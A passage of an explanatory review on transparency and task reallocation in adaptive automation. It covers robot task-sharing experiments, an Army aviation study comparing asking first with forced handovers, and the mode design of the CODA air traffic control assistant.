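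Johnson found that changes triggered by the operator's state brought the largest benefits, followed by those triggered by events, but gives no figures for this ranking. Changes triggered by performance brought the smallest and least consistent benefits, and the review suggests that people may experience them as a correction. The main experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern, because workload was lowest in the adaptive condition even though it used a performance trigger. This may be because the message didn't mention poor performance, so operators had little cause to feel criticised. If so, telling operators that their poor performance triggered a helpful change could make the change less welcome.

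The review nevertheless recommends that adaptive systems show their current mode, preferably with the reason for it, and let people override them quickly. It reports that trust was better calibrated when systems communicated their actions clearly, and that trust was lower in one study where the automation changed modes too often or without a clear reason. Readers can't easily check the pooled results, because the paper gives approximate values and doesn't identify all 35 studies.

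There is also little evidence on whether people keep their skills. None of the studies measured this over the long term, and only two tested how well people did the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static help, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive help. If a working agreement returns a task to a person when the automation fails, that person must still be able to do it.

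## Robots that share out work among one or several people

A robot that divides work among several people needs to tell all of them when the division changes. If it tells only one, the others keep working from the old division, and the person who was told may assume that everyone else was too. A spoken report can inform a whole crew in the same room, but people working through separate screens can miss changes made by each other as well as by the robot.

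### Two people and nine robots

Most research on transparency has involved a single operator, so *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) studied pairs of people who shared nine robots. Each person had a tablet that showed the room through its camera, with virtual copies of the robots and objects drawn over the real ones. Dragging a virtual robot sent the real one to a new position. Dragging a large virtual object made a team of robots surround the real object and push it to where the virtual one had been placed.

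Either operator could command any robot, and if both commanded the same one at the same time, it followed the command that arrived last. One operator could therefore accidentally take a robot from the other. Unless the screen showed the teammate's command, the operator who lost the robot would see only that it was going the wrong way.

The researchers compared four versions of the display.

| Version | About the robots | About the teammate | Where it appeared |
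|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | |
| Central | An arrow for each robot's heading and a label reading "Idle", "Reach" or "Error" | The teammate's commands as they happened | On the robots and objects, so only when the camera pointed at them |
| Peripheral | Icons that lit up for active robots and moving objects, with a blinking red mark for errors | The teammate's last three commands, and a red icon on any object the teammate had reserved | At the edges of the screen |
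| Mixed | Both sets | Both sets | Both places |

The red icon comes closest to announcing who owns a task, because it appears before any robot has started and shows that a teammate intends to move an object. Each person could reserve only one object at a time.

Nine pairs of university students played four eight-minute games, one with each version, in random order. They earned points by getting the robots to move six objects into a goal area. After each game, the students rated their awareness, workload and trust.

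The students felt they understood their teammate's intentions and actions best with the mixed display and worst with none. The peripheral display came second for intentions, probably because it was always in view. The central display showed a teammate's command only to someone already looking at the right robot, the same problem as Ana's unwatched East queue in the dispatch room.

The central display ranked first for understanding the robots themselves and the mixed display only third, so the extra panels may have got in the way. The students reported the least effort with the mixed display and the least frustration with the peripheral one. Neither mental demand nor points scored differed significantly between the four conditions. But the comparison of points used nine pairs who were improving from game to game, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

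All the awareness results are self-ratings. On SART, the questionnaire used in the nuclear experiments, only the ratings for the amount and quality of information differed significantly. The researchers didn't test awareness directly, which they could have done by asking each student what the teammate was about to do and checking the answer with the teammate. They also concluded that people prefer the central display to the peripheral one, based on a split of ten students to eight.

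A team's average rating can also hide the fact that one member has lost track of what is happening. In Patel and Pinciroli's *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), pairs worked either in fixed roles or with a free choice of what to do and how to control the robots. In the fixed roles, one operator told the robots where to take objects and the other positioned robots directly. The operator who directed the transport reported much less concentration and engagement in the fixed role than with free choice, and the researchers judged that the role left this operator out of the loop. The other operator's ratings were similar in both conditions.

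### What people know when a robot makes the schedule

People may be happy to let a robot divide the work. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes a small assembly line in which a participant and a human assistant could fetch kits of Lego parts and build them into a model, while a mobile robot could only fetch. Twenty-four participants each tried three ways of assigning the tasks, and the robot always decided the order.

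| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to make the schedule | Average time to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Letting the robot assign everything saved nearly six minutes in total, most of it in planning. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to like partial control best. Some disagreed, and one wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested that the robot assign tasks but let people override it.

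The experiment measured speed and preference, but not whether people who handed over the scheduling still knew what their team was doing. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, tested this with a freeze probe. Twenty new participants did a similar Lego task, each under only one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the finished schedule and didn't know that anyone would question them about it. About 200 seconds in, the experimenter stopped the work and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next.

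The researchers scored the answers by counting errors. For each team member *a*, let *C*ₐ be the correct set of tasks and *R*ₐ the set that the participant named:

errors = Σₐ ( |*R*ₐ ∖ *C*ₐ| + |*C*ₐ ∖ *R*ₐ| )

The first term counts tasks that the participant wrongly gave to that member, and the second counts tasks that the participant left out. In the dispatch room, after the silent switch from districts to urgency, Ana would claim call 2 and leave out call 5, which makes two errors. She would also give call 5 to the assistant and leave out its call 2, for a total of four. Ben would score four as well, even though he is right about his own calls. If someone then explained the new rule only to Ana, she would score zero and Ben would still score four, so their average of two would not match either person's score.

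| Average number of errors about | Participant assigned the tasks | Shared | Robot assigned the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What everyone was doing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| What everyone had already done | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

People made the most errors when the robot assigned everything. They made significantly more errors about current tasks than when they shared the scheduling with the robot, and significantly more about completed tasks than when they did the scheduling themselves. The researchers report no significant difference for future tasks, which a new allocation strategy would affect most. Each group had only about seven people, so the averages are rough.

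People who had assigned all the tasks were more confident about current tasks than people who had shared the job, even though they made slightly more errors. People with a robot-made schedule were also less confident than those who had assigned everything, so they had some sense of having lost track.

The result is also relevant to working agreements, because Miller wants people to learn the division of work beforehand. These participants had all just read theirs, but those who had made no decisions about it still knew less. Choosing who does what probably forces people to think about each task, while reading a finished list does not. People who made the schedule also spent longer with it, because they then had the same three minutes to study it as everyone else, and that may explain part of the difference.

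Thus people in the later experiment knew least under the arrangement that people in the earlier one liked best. Gombolay and colleagues advise leaving the main decisions to a person if that person is likely to need to step in and reassign work. If intervention is unlikely, or mistakes would do little harm, they favour the robot for its speed. Two further experiments in the same paper found that people thought better of a robot that gave them tasks they liked and kept them busy, but these experiments measured only opinions, not knowledge.

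### A robot that fits its work around a person's

A robot can also assign tasks only to itself. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that works this way. It sits across a table from a person, and together they arrange flat coloured pieces into figures. The person may place any available piece at any time and can tell the robot aloud what to work on.

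The robot first has to know what the person is doing. It uses Shannon entropy, *H*, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, and mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

A piece lying on the table reveals nothing about a moving hand. A piece in the hand moves with it, so the mutual information rises. The monitoring has four steps:

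1. A camera above the table tracks the hand and the pieces. The software calculates their distance and mutual information over roughly the last second.
2. If the hand is on average within 15 centimetres of a piece and the mutual information is above zero, the software concludes that the person is handling the piece. It then keeps the robot away from that piece and from tasks that could get in the person's way.
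3. As the piece settles into the figure, its distance from a reference point there stops varying, so the entropy of that distance falls. The software takes this as a sign that the person is placing the piece.
4. When the hand goes idle, the software compares what it has recorded with a stored demonstration of each task. A match means that the person has finished the task. If the right piece is in the wrong place, the software records an error.

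The monitoring detects which tasks the person has started, finished or got wrong, and the robot's next choice depends on that. It can't detect that the person has become unhappy with the division of work, or that a different division would suit the team better.

The software calculates a cost, *c*, for every task by multiplying five factors. The robot takes the task with the lowest cost above zero.

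| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| The person's progress | 1 if not done, 0 if done correctly, 0.001 if done wrongly |
| The robot's progress | 1 if not done, 0 once the robot has taken it |
| Constraints | 1 if the robot can do it now, 0 if it can't |
| Spoken preference | 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do it, 100 if the person wants to do it, 1 if neither |
| Nearness to the person's hand | Up to 1, with higher values for nearer pieces |

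A language model, GPT-5.1, supplies only the preference values. It receives a transcript of the request and a description of each task, including the objects involved and what must be done first. It then returns one of the three values for each task.

Suppose a woman asks the robot to build the figure of a man while she builds a tree. The man's head is 40 centimetres from her hand, his foot 80 and the top of the tree 20. The software divides 1 by each distance and scales the results so that the largest is 1, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 1. If all three pieces are available, the costs are:

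- head: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- foot: 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025
- treetop: 100 × 1 = 100

The robot takes the foot, leaves the head for later and avoids the tree while it has anything else to do.

If she has put the tree's trunk in the wrong place, 40 centimetres from her hand, the trunk's cost is 0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.05. Merlo and colleagues intend the factor of 0.001 to make the robot correct mistakes immediately, but by this arithmetic the robot would place the man's foot and head first, because her claim to the tree partly offsets that factor.

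Such a correction is an unrequested handover in which the robot takes back a task the person thinks is finished. A screen beside the robot shows the target figure and the robot's current task, so the person can see which piece it is about to move but not why.

She could also be wrong about whether a request has worked. If the language model returns an invalid value, the software discards the whole list and treats her as having no preferences. The screen shows only the current task, so she might not find out until the robot reaches for the wrong piece. Even a valid request takes effect only when the robot finishes what it is doing, so for some seconds she can't tell whether the robot has accepted it. A short confirmation, such as "I'll start on the man after this piece", would help in both cases.

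### Free choice against assigned tasks

Merlo and colleagues tested the approach with 14 students and staff at the Italian Institute of Technology. Each person worked with the robot under two conditions, in random order, to assemble two figures with 14 pieces in total. In one, people chose their own pieces and gave the robot at least one spoken request. In the other, the software assigned pieces to both the person and the robot, and people could place only the pieces assigned to them on the screen.

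The camera system became too slow with so many pieces, so an experimenter recorded by hand which ones people had placed. The full monitoring had worked in a pilot with one expert user, but the larger experiment didn't test it.

People finished sooner and spent less time idle with free choice. They also reported significantly less frustration, but scores on the other five workload scales did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 14 people preferred free choice, one liked both equally and one preferred assigned tasks.

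Some of the time saved came from people doing more of the work. With assigned tasks, each person placed seven pieces and the robot set the pace. With free choice, people placed 8.7 on average, leaving the robot with 5.3, about 24 percent fewer than with assigned tasks. The free-choice condition also let people make requests, so the experiment can't separate the language model's contribution from the effect of free choice, although the model interpreted every request correctly.

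People rated the robot's choices as clearer and its next action as more predictable with free choice. The researchers also asked which factors they thought had influenced the allocation. With free choice, everyone correctly named voice commands. With assigned tasks, only 31 percent named the real factors, which were the distance to the pieces and the constraints on their order. Another 38 percent couldn't understand the rule and 30 percent hadn't paid attention to it. (The paper adds that 1 percent thought the allocation was random, which is impossible with 14 people, so these figures are approximate at best.)

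This question tests people's knowledge of the allocation strategy, which few other experiments have tried to do, but the two conditions weren't equally hard. In one, people only had to remember that they had spoken to the robot, while in the other they had to work out a hidden rule about distance.

### Trusting the robot without understanding it

The participant who preferred assigned tasks trusted the robot because it seemed to be optimising the collaboration, but admitted not understanding how it made its decisions. The robot actually followed a simple rule that favoured giving the person the nearest of the pieces that could go next, and people took longer on average to finish under this rule.

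This participant trusted the robot, in the sense of being willing to rely on it, without knowing its allocation strategy. The same person may still have known who owned each task, because the screen showed both assignments. Trust, knowledge of ownership and knowledge of the strategy can therefore occur separately, and a questionnaire about trust measures neither kind of knowledge. People may give a high trust rating because they have worked out what the robot does or because they have stopped trying to.

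This matters when the strategy changes, because someone who never had a rule in mind can't notice that the robot has started using a different one, and a person who is content to follow assignments has little reason to look for the rule. Another participant used spoken requests to divide the table into a human area and a robot area, and said this made the robot more predictable. That person would have noticed at once if the robot had reached into the human area.

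### Chess players who switch roles themselves

People can also make every change themselves. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), using a form of chess in which two partners make each move together. The "brain" picks a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. Twenty-one members of a chess club played a game with an AI partner and chose their own role before every move. They switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

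The players chose the division of work themselves, so it could not change without their knowledge, and the researchers had no need to test for silent changes. They knew who did what but still had trouble predicting their AI partner's moves, because nobody had told them how strong it was. Some players took a particular role on an obvious move just to see what the AI would do. The AI was a program of fixed, intermediate strength that imitated human play, including mistakes, but after some baffling moves one player became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose.

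Switching also had drawbacks. One player described the "brain" role as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also guessing what the AI would do with it. The team's moves were worse after a switch, losing an average of 0.79 pawns in a chess engine's evaluation, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. This doesn't prove that switching caused the mistakes, because players may have switched when they were already confused, although a measure of how critical the position was did not differ beforehand.

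Players looked at more of the board before a switch, so a system might be able to anticipate one. Nargund and colleagues trained a program to predict switches from eye movements, the position and the player's earlier choices. About half of the switches it predicted didn't happen, and it missed 44 percent of the real ones. A system that acted on these predictions would often push people into a role they didn't want. The researchers suggest using the predictions to time an offer of help and letting the player decide whether to switch.

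### Which experiments tested knowledge of task ownership

Control switched most often in Chanel, Roy and colleagues' *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (2020). Eighteen students fought simulated fires with a robot that they sometimes drove and sometimes only supervised. Control had a 50 percent chance of changing every ten seconds, which comes to about 30 changes in a full ten-minute mission. The researchers tracked how often participants looked at an on-screen panel showing the current mode, but did not ask them who was driving.

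| Experiment | Did it test whether people knew who owned which task? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues, Lego with a freeze probe | Yes | Errors about the team's tasks, and confidence |
| Gombolay and colleagues, Lego without a freeze probe | No | Speed and preference |
| Patel and colleagues, nine shared robots | No | Self-rated awareness, workload and trust, and points scored |
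| Patel and Pinciroli, fixed and free roles | No | Self-rated awareness, workload and trust |
| Merlo and colleagues, shared assembly | No, but it asked what influenced the allocation | Time, workload, ratings and preference |
| Nargund and colleagues, chess | No | Role choices, eye movements, move quality and trust |
| Chanel and colleagues, firefighting | No | Fires put out, actions, eye movements, heart activity and workload |

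The only experiment that tested whether people knew who was assigned each task used a fixed schedule. The experiment therefore measured how much people forget or never learn about a division of work they have just read, but not whether they notice when a robot changes it.

Researchers could find that out by letting a robot change its allocation rule partway through a job and announcing the change to everyone in some teams, one person in others and nobody in the rest. They would then have to question each person separately. Gombolay and colleagues' questionnaire already includes a suitable question about who would finish the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out. People can't answer it by reciting the schedule they read at the start.

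## Army pilots and an automated assistant: more information against asking first

An experiment with US Army aviators tested whether people could say who had been doing what after a machine had reassigned tasks, which none of the experiments with shared robots did. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 aviators an assistant that took over tasks when they had too much to do and returned them when they had too little.

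Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested two ways of keeping the aviators informed. The assistant could ask before it moved a task, and an extra panel could show the workload estimate behind its decisions. They concluded that an assistant should ask for consent and that designers should normally hide the panel. Their results support asking fairly well, but several averages in their main table favour keeping the panel.

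### How the assistant decided

The aviators had flown about 2,590 hours on average, but they worked at a desktop simulation that people without flight training can also use. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe the software, which combines four simplified cockpit tasks:

- **Monitoring.** When one of four lights comes on, press the matching joystick button. The aviators had five seconds to do so.
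- **Communications.** Listen for your own call sign and set the radio as the voice instructs.
- **Tracking.** Use the joystick to hold a drifting circle inside a square.
- **Fuel.** Switch pumps on and off to keep two tanks near 2,000 units, although pumps sometimes fail.

The assistant could do any of these tasks, but the researchers set it to score about 80 out of 100, or 85 for tracking, which is similar to a beginner or slightly better. Handing everything over was therefore not always the best strategy.

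The assistant chose which task to move in four steps:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers used a workload model called IMPRINT to score all 192 combinations of tasks that could arise. The model takes account of how much tasks interfere with one another, so a combination's score isn't simply the sum of its parts.
2. During a session, the software looked up the score for the current combination. It also had the script of coming events, so it could project the workload five seconds ahead.
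3. If the workload rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would help most.
4. If the workload fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back.

For example, suppose the upper limit is 40 and an aviator's current tasks score 50. Without the fuel task they would score 44, and without communications they would score 35. The assistant would pick communications. (These numbers are invented.)

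The trigger depended on the tasks an aviator had in hand, so two aviators with the same tasks got the same score even if only one of them was coping. The researchers made this simplification because workload estimates based on heart rate, pupils or brain activity are still too noisy to control such a system reliably.

### Suggested and forced handovers

Four switches in the lower left corner of the screen, one for each task, turned the automation on and off. With suggested handovers, a task's switch turned red when the assistant proposed to take the task and green when it proposed to give it back. The aviator decided whether to act on the suggestion. With forced handovers, the assistant moved the task without asking. The aviators couldn't refuse, take a task back early or hand over a different one.

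The extra panel, on the right of the screen, plotted the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a handover, so an aviator could watch the workload approach the upper limit and expect the assistant to step in. Without the panel, the aviators had only the switches. The panel also gave them some control over how the assistant made its decisions.

Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, and the researchers varied the order. During each session, freeze probes based on SAGAT tested all three levels of situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues give an example for each level:

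- Perception: which monitoring lights are on?
- Comprehension: which tasks did the assistant do at any point in the previous round?
- Projection: how many seconds remain until the next request to rate your workload?

The comprehension question directly tests whether people know who has been doing what. But it covers the recent past, so an aviator could answer it correctly and still be unsure who had the fuel task at that moment.

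| Average | Forced, no panel | Forced, with panel | Suggested, no panel | Suggested, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring score | 63.8 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Communications score | 47.7 | 40.8 | 61.7 | 76.7 |
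| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |

The table leaves out the minus signs that Vogl and colleagues put in front of the three performance measures.

### What asking first achieved

Comprehension was 0.20 higher on average when the assistant asked first, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). The aviators also did much better at communications. They reported about the same workload whether or not the assistant asked, so answering its suggestions doesn't seem to have felt like much extra work.

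Perception was significantly lower with suggested handovers, by about 0.08 on average, a drawback of asking first that Vogl and colleagues say little about. This may be because an aviator deciding what to do about a red switch can't study the monitoring lights at the same time.

It's harder to say why asking helped the aviators keep track of the assistant's work. With a suggestion, the aviator learns which task may move before it moves, has to think about the change, and then makes it with a click. Any of these could make the handover easier to remember. Similarly, in the Lego experiment, people who assigned the tasks themselves made fewer errors about completed work than people who only read the robot's schedule.

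To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another condition in which the assistant announced that it was about to take a task and then took it. If notice alone produced most of the benefit, a designer could spare people the decision, but if the benefit came from making the decision, an announcement would be a poor substitute for a request.

The aviators could also decline suggestions, which makes the comprehension scores harder to compare. An aviator who declined every suggestion could answer "none" each time without keeping track of anything. With suggested handovers, the assistant did the work only about 15 percent of the time without the panel and 9 percent with it. The standard deviations were roughly twice the averages, so a few aviators probably used the assistant a lot and many hardly used it. Comparing the scores of aviators who accepted similar numbers of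 handovers would show whether declining suggestions affected the results.

A request also seems likely to fail when people are too busy to consider it, and this assistant made its requests when the estimated workload was high. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) provides some evidence that people can still follow requests when they're busy. Seventeen Army aviators used the same software and assistant. The assistant prompted them to switch it on when their performance dropped, but they could also do so unprompted. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they didn't.

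The aviators in that study also handed over tasks without being prompted. They did so for the fuel task in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications and monitoring in only about 25 each. Automation they started unprompted contributed more to their total use of the assistant than automation they started after a prompt. The assistant raised their task scores by about one point for every extra 10 percent of the time they used it, but did not lower their reported workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the assistant. People can therefore still be attending to a task after handing it over, so a designer who counts only the tasks the assistant has taken will overestimate how much it has helped.

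### Does looking at an automated task mean distrust?

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that asking first builds trust. The evidence comes mainly from where the aviators looked. With forced handovers, they spent 18 percent of their looking time on the fuel task while the assistant was doing it when they had no panel, and 33 percent when they had one. With suggested handovers, the figures were 12 and 14 percent. This was the only individual trust measure that differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ.

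The researchers treat looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust, but it could equally be a sensible way to recover after a forced handover. An aviator who has just lost the fuel task without warning may need to find out what the assistant is doing with it, and will need to know the fuel levels when the task comes back. Operators in the mine-disposal experiment lost some awareness after every change of control, even when a sound and an icon announced it. An aviator who never looks at an automated task would be rated very trusting on this measure but could be badly prepared to take the task back.

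The time spent looking also depends on how long the assistant had the task. The assistant did the work about 10 percent of the time with forced handovers and 12 percent with suggested ones, so these averages don't show that forced handovers inflated the use of automation, as the researchers argue.

### The case against the panel

Vogl and colleagues write that the panel raised workload, harmed multitasking and monitoring, and reduced comprehension and projection. Their table clearly supports only the claim about comprehension.

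Projection was significantly better with the panel, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 without it (p < .001). This contradicts the report's summary, which lists projection as higher in the sessions without the panel.

The multitasking result is easier to misread because of how the researchers scored it. They wanted higher numbers to mean higher workload on every measure in the group. For measures on which a higher number meant better performance, they therefore reversed the sign:

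reported score = −(original score)

With suggested handovers, the reported multitasking scores were −0.64 without the panel and −0.83 with it. Lower scores are better, so the aviators multitasked more efficiently with the panel. This was the panel's strongest effect on any single measure. Monitoring was also significantly better with the panel, but by only about two points out of 100.

The aviators also did not report that the panel made them work harder. Their workload ratings, both during the task and on the questionnaire afterwards, did not differ significantly between conditions, and the average questionnaire rating was lowest when handovers were suggested and the panel was present. The claim of higher workload rests on a test that combined ten measures, including the performance scores. Such a test can show that two conditions differ, but finding out which was better requires looking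 at the individual measures.

Another analysis in the report may explain how the direction became reversed. It finds the weighted score that best separates sessions with the panel from sessions without it. In the awareness data, projection had a negative weight and sessions without the panel had higher scores, which points to lower projection without the panel, as in the table. But the researchers interpreted the higher scores as better projection. The workload analysis has a similar problem, because multitasking and monitoring had positive weights after the researchers reversed their signs.

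A lost minus sign is therefore the simplest explanation, but an error in the table itself can't be ruled out without checking the original data. The report is also inconsistent on this point, since its conclusion states that the panel supported projection. It lists the small sample, the all-or-nothing versions of each design, the short exposure and the simplified simulation as limitations, but doesn't mention this discrepancy. No correction or journal version seems to have appeared.

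### How much the panel helped, and what it cost

The projection scores also call for caution, because the moving graph may simply have helped the aviators judge time. The example question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which came every 30 seconds. Mode awareness concerns which task the assistant will take next, not when a rating is due.

One of the projection averages also looks odd. With forced handovers and no panel, the average was 0.21 and the standard deviation was 0.41. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.21 allows a standard deviation of only about

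√(0.21 × 0.79) ≈ 0.41

Scores reach that maximum only if everyone gets either 0 or 1. The standard deviations in the other three conditions were between 0.14 and 0.24, so many of those scores must have been between 0 and 1. Unless the figure is a misprint, the questions or the scoring may have differed between conditions. The size of the panel's advantage is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear in the table.

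However, the panel reduced comprehension by 0.13 with forced handovers. The aviators also looked back at the tracking task less often when the panel was added, though their tracking scores hardly changed. The panel gave them one more place to look and may have drawn their attention away from the switches, which showed what the assistant was doing. Something similar may have happened in the nuclear start-up experiment, where operators with separate displays about the automation noticed fewer problems in the plant.

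Part of the fall in comprehension may have come from the assistant doing more of the work, which would have given the aviators more to remember. With forced handovers, the assistant did the work about 6 percent of the time without the panel and 14 percent with it, perhaps because the aviators could use the panel to adjust its decisions. That difference was not statistically significant.

When the assistant suggested handovers, comprehension was only 0.03 lower with the panel, projection was 0.18 higher, and multitasking was better. Based on these averages, designers who follow the advice to ask first have little reason to hide the panel. The case for hiding it is stronger when the assistant forces handovers, which Vogl and colleagues recommend only for emergencies, such as an imminent collision. In those cases, they also recommend that the system justify taking control and give the crew a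 quick way to take it back.

### No condition was clearly silent

The switches stayed on the screen in all four conditions, so even an aviator with forced handovers and no panel could check which tasks the assistant had. That condition is closer to a cockpit with mode labels than to the dispatch room, where Ana had no indication that the rule had changed. The comprehension score of 0.70 suggests that visible switches don't guarantee awareness, but it can't show how much worse the aviators would have done without them.

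The panel showed the workload and the limits continuously instead of announcing each handover. An aviator had to notice the line crossing a limit and work out what would change. Vogl and colleagues don't list the next task to move among the things the panel displayed. An announcement such as "Taking communications now" would have named the task when it moved, without adding a graph to watch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that telling people about handovers burdens them, although the paper's advice to prefer "opaque" displays could easily be read that way.

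The panel's explanation was also incomplete. It could show an aviator that a handover was due because the estimated workload was too high, but not why the assistant had chosen communications rather than fuel. That choice depended on the scores for combinations of tasks, and the aviators would have needed those scores to predict it.

Finally, each aviator worked alone, so the experiment can't show how to keep a whole team informed when only one member gives consent.

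### What other experiments say about extra information

Vogl and colleagues warn that an extra panel may take more attention than it is worth, but neither of the two earlier publications they cite gives that warning much support.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency. Nine measured awareness, and none found that more information made it worse. Only two found higher workload. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other, they had more text to read.

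The benefits depended on what people had to do. In six studies they responded to an agent's proposals, and more information generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones without raising their workload. In five they supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary, and more information tended to improve their awareness and performance. In the remaining six they only watched, and the evidence was unclear. Suggested handovers are a kind of proposal, so the review gives some reason to expect the panel to help with those. Forced handovers don't fit any of the three groups well.

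The evidence in the review has its own weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also measured awareness in different ways. In one that used both SAGAT and the SART questionnaire, more information improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. Similarly, the aviators' SART ratings in the Army experiment did not differ significantly between conditions, so the researchers would have found no benefit from asking first if they had relied on those ratings alone.

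The other publication, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment with 193 people, most of them students. They chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a program recommending one of the two. Everyone could see the program's final scores for each vehicle, and half the participants could also see how it had calculated them. Those who saw the calculations made faster and more accurate decisions and reported lower workload.

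Showing people the program's calculations stopped them from rejecting too much of its good advice when it was right only 65 percent of the time, but did not stop them from accepting its occasional bad advice when it was right 90 percent of the time. The errors were visible on the screen, but people who expect good advice have less reason to look for them. Pilots who don't expect a mode change miss the label for much the same reason.

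These participants had up to a minute for each decision and nothing else to do. The Army aviators were doing four tasks at once, so time spent on a panel left less for the other tasks. A display that saves effort in the first setting could still be a distraction in the second. Vogl and colleagues may be right that it would distract pilots in a real helicopter, although their averages don't show this clearly.

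### Letting people ask for the details

As a compromise, Vogl and colleagues propose showing the extra information only during certain phases of a flight or when the crew asks for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested showing it on request in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The task was again to choose between two vehicles with the help of a program that was right 80 percent of the time. In some missions the researchers fixed the amount of information at low or high, and in others the students chose the amount themselves.

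Participants chose the high level in only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though it added no waiting time and little clutter. Individuals varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for more information and 12 always did.

In the first experiment, the students rated the difficulty of each mission from 1 to 10 before it began. On average, they gave a rating of 5.5 to the missions for which they later asked for more information and 3.9 to the others. The stakes had no significant effect on their choice. They chose the high level in 40 percent of the high-risk missions and 37 percent of the low-risk ones, although mistakes in high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

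The students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose the level than when it was fixed at high or low. But there was little room for improvement, because even the fixed high level did not help them significantly more than the fixed low level. They reported more workload with the choice in the first experiment but not in the second.

Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined these results with those of four earlier experiments that used much the same task. Across all six, people with the fixed high level made faster and more accurate decisions, reported less workload, trusted the program more and were more inclined to agree with it. The improvement came from accepting more of the good advice, not from rejecting more of the bad. This matters because a person could be right 80 percent of the time without reading anything, simply by accepting every recommendation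 from a program that is right 80 percent of the time.

Information on demand is a particularly weak remedy for silent changes. The students asked for details when a mission looked difficult, but work can still look normal after a silent change. Ana would have no more reason to press a button for details about the East than to check its queue. Such a button would be more useful after the assistant had told her which calls were now hers. When she had time, she could press a button marked "Why?" to see its reasons.

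## An air traffic control assistant designed never to change mode silently

CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) is a European research prototype that takes over small routine jobs when an air traffic controller is busy. It is meant for en-route controllers, who look after aircraft flying between airports. Its designers wanted it to signal every change of mode and always show who owns each task. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe the rule that makes CODA change mode, the display that shows the change, and three workshops in which controllers criticised the design. They did not measure whether the design improves awareness or performance. Four controllers tried a simpler version in a separate simulation.

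### Three modes, and what silence means in each

| Mode | What CODA does | What happens to a task if the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | It stays where the controller put it |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking the task and waits for approval | It stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto | It goes to CODA |

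Doing nothing has opposite results in the last two modes. Suppose a controller is talking to a pilot when CODA offers to take a task. If she wrongly believes that CODA is in Proactive-Strong, she may stay silent and expect CODA to do the task. But CODA is waiting for her approval, so nobody does it, as with call 5 in the dispatch room. If she wrongly believes that CODA needs her approval, she may stay silent and CODA will take a task she meant to keep.

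The designers chose three modes because two could not separate recommending a handover from starting one, and controllers might have confused the modes if there were many more. Army aviators in the experiment kept better track of the assistant's work when it asked first, which favours Proactive-Light when there is time to ask.

The display has to show who owns each task as well as the mode, because the controller can make exceptions to the mode. She can give CODA a task even in Manual, and she can keep a particular flight under manual control when CODA is in a stronger mode. Because either side can start a change, Veyrié and colleagues call CODA a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation.

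### Which tasks CODA may take

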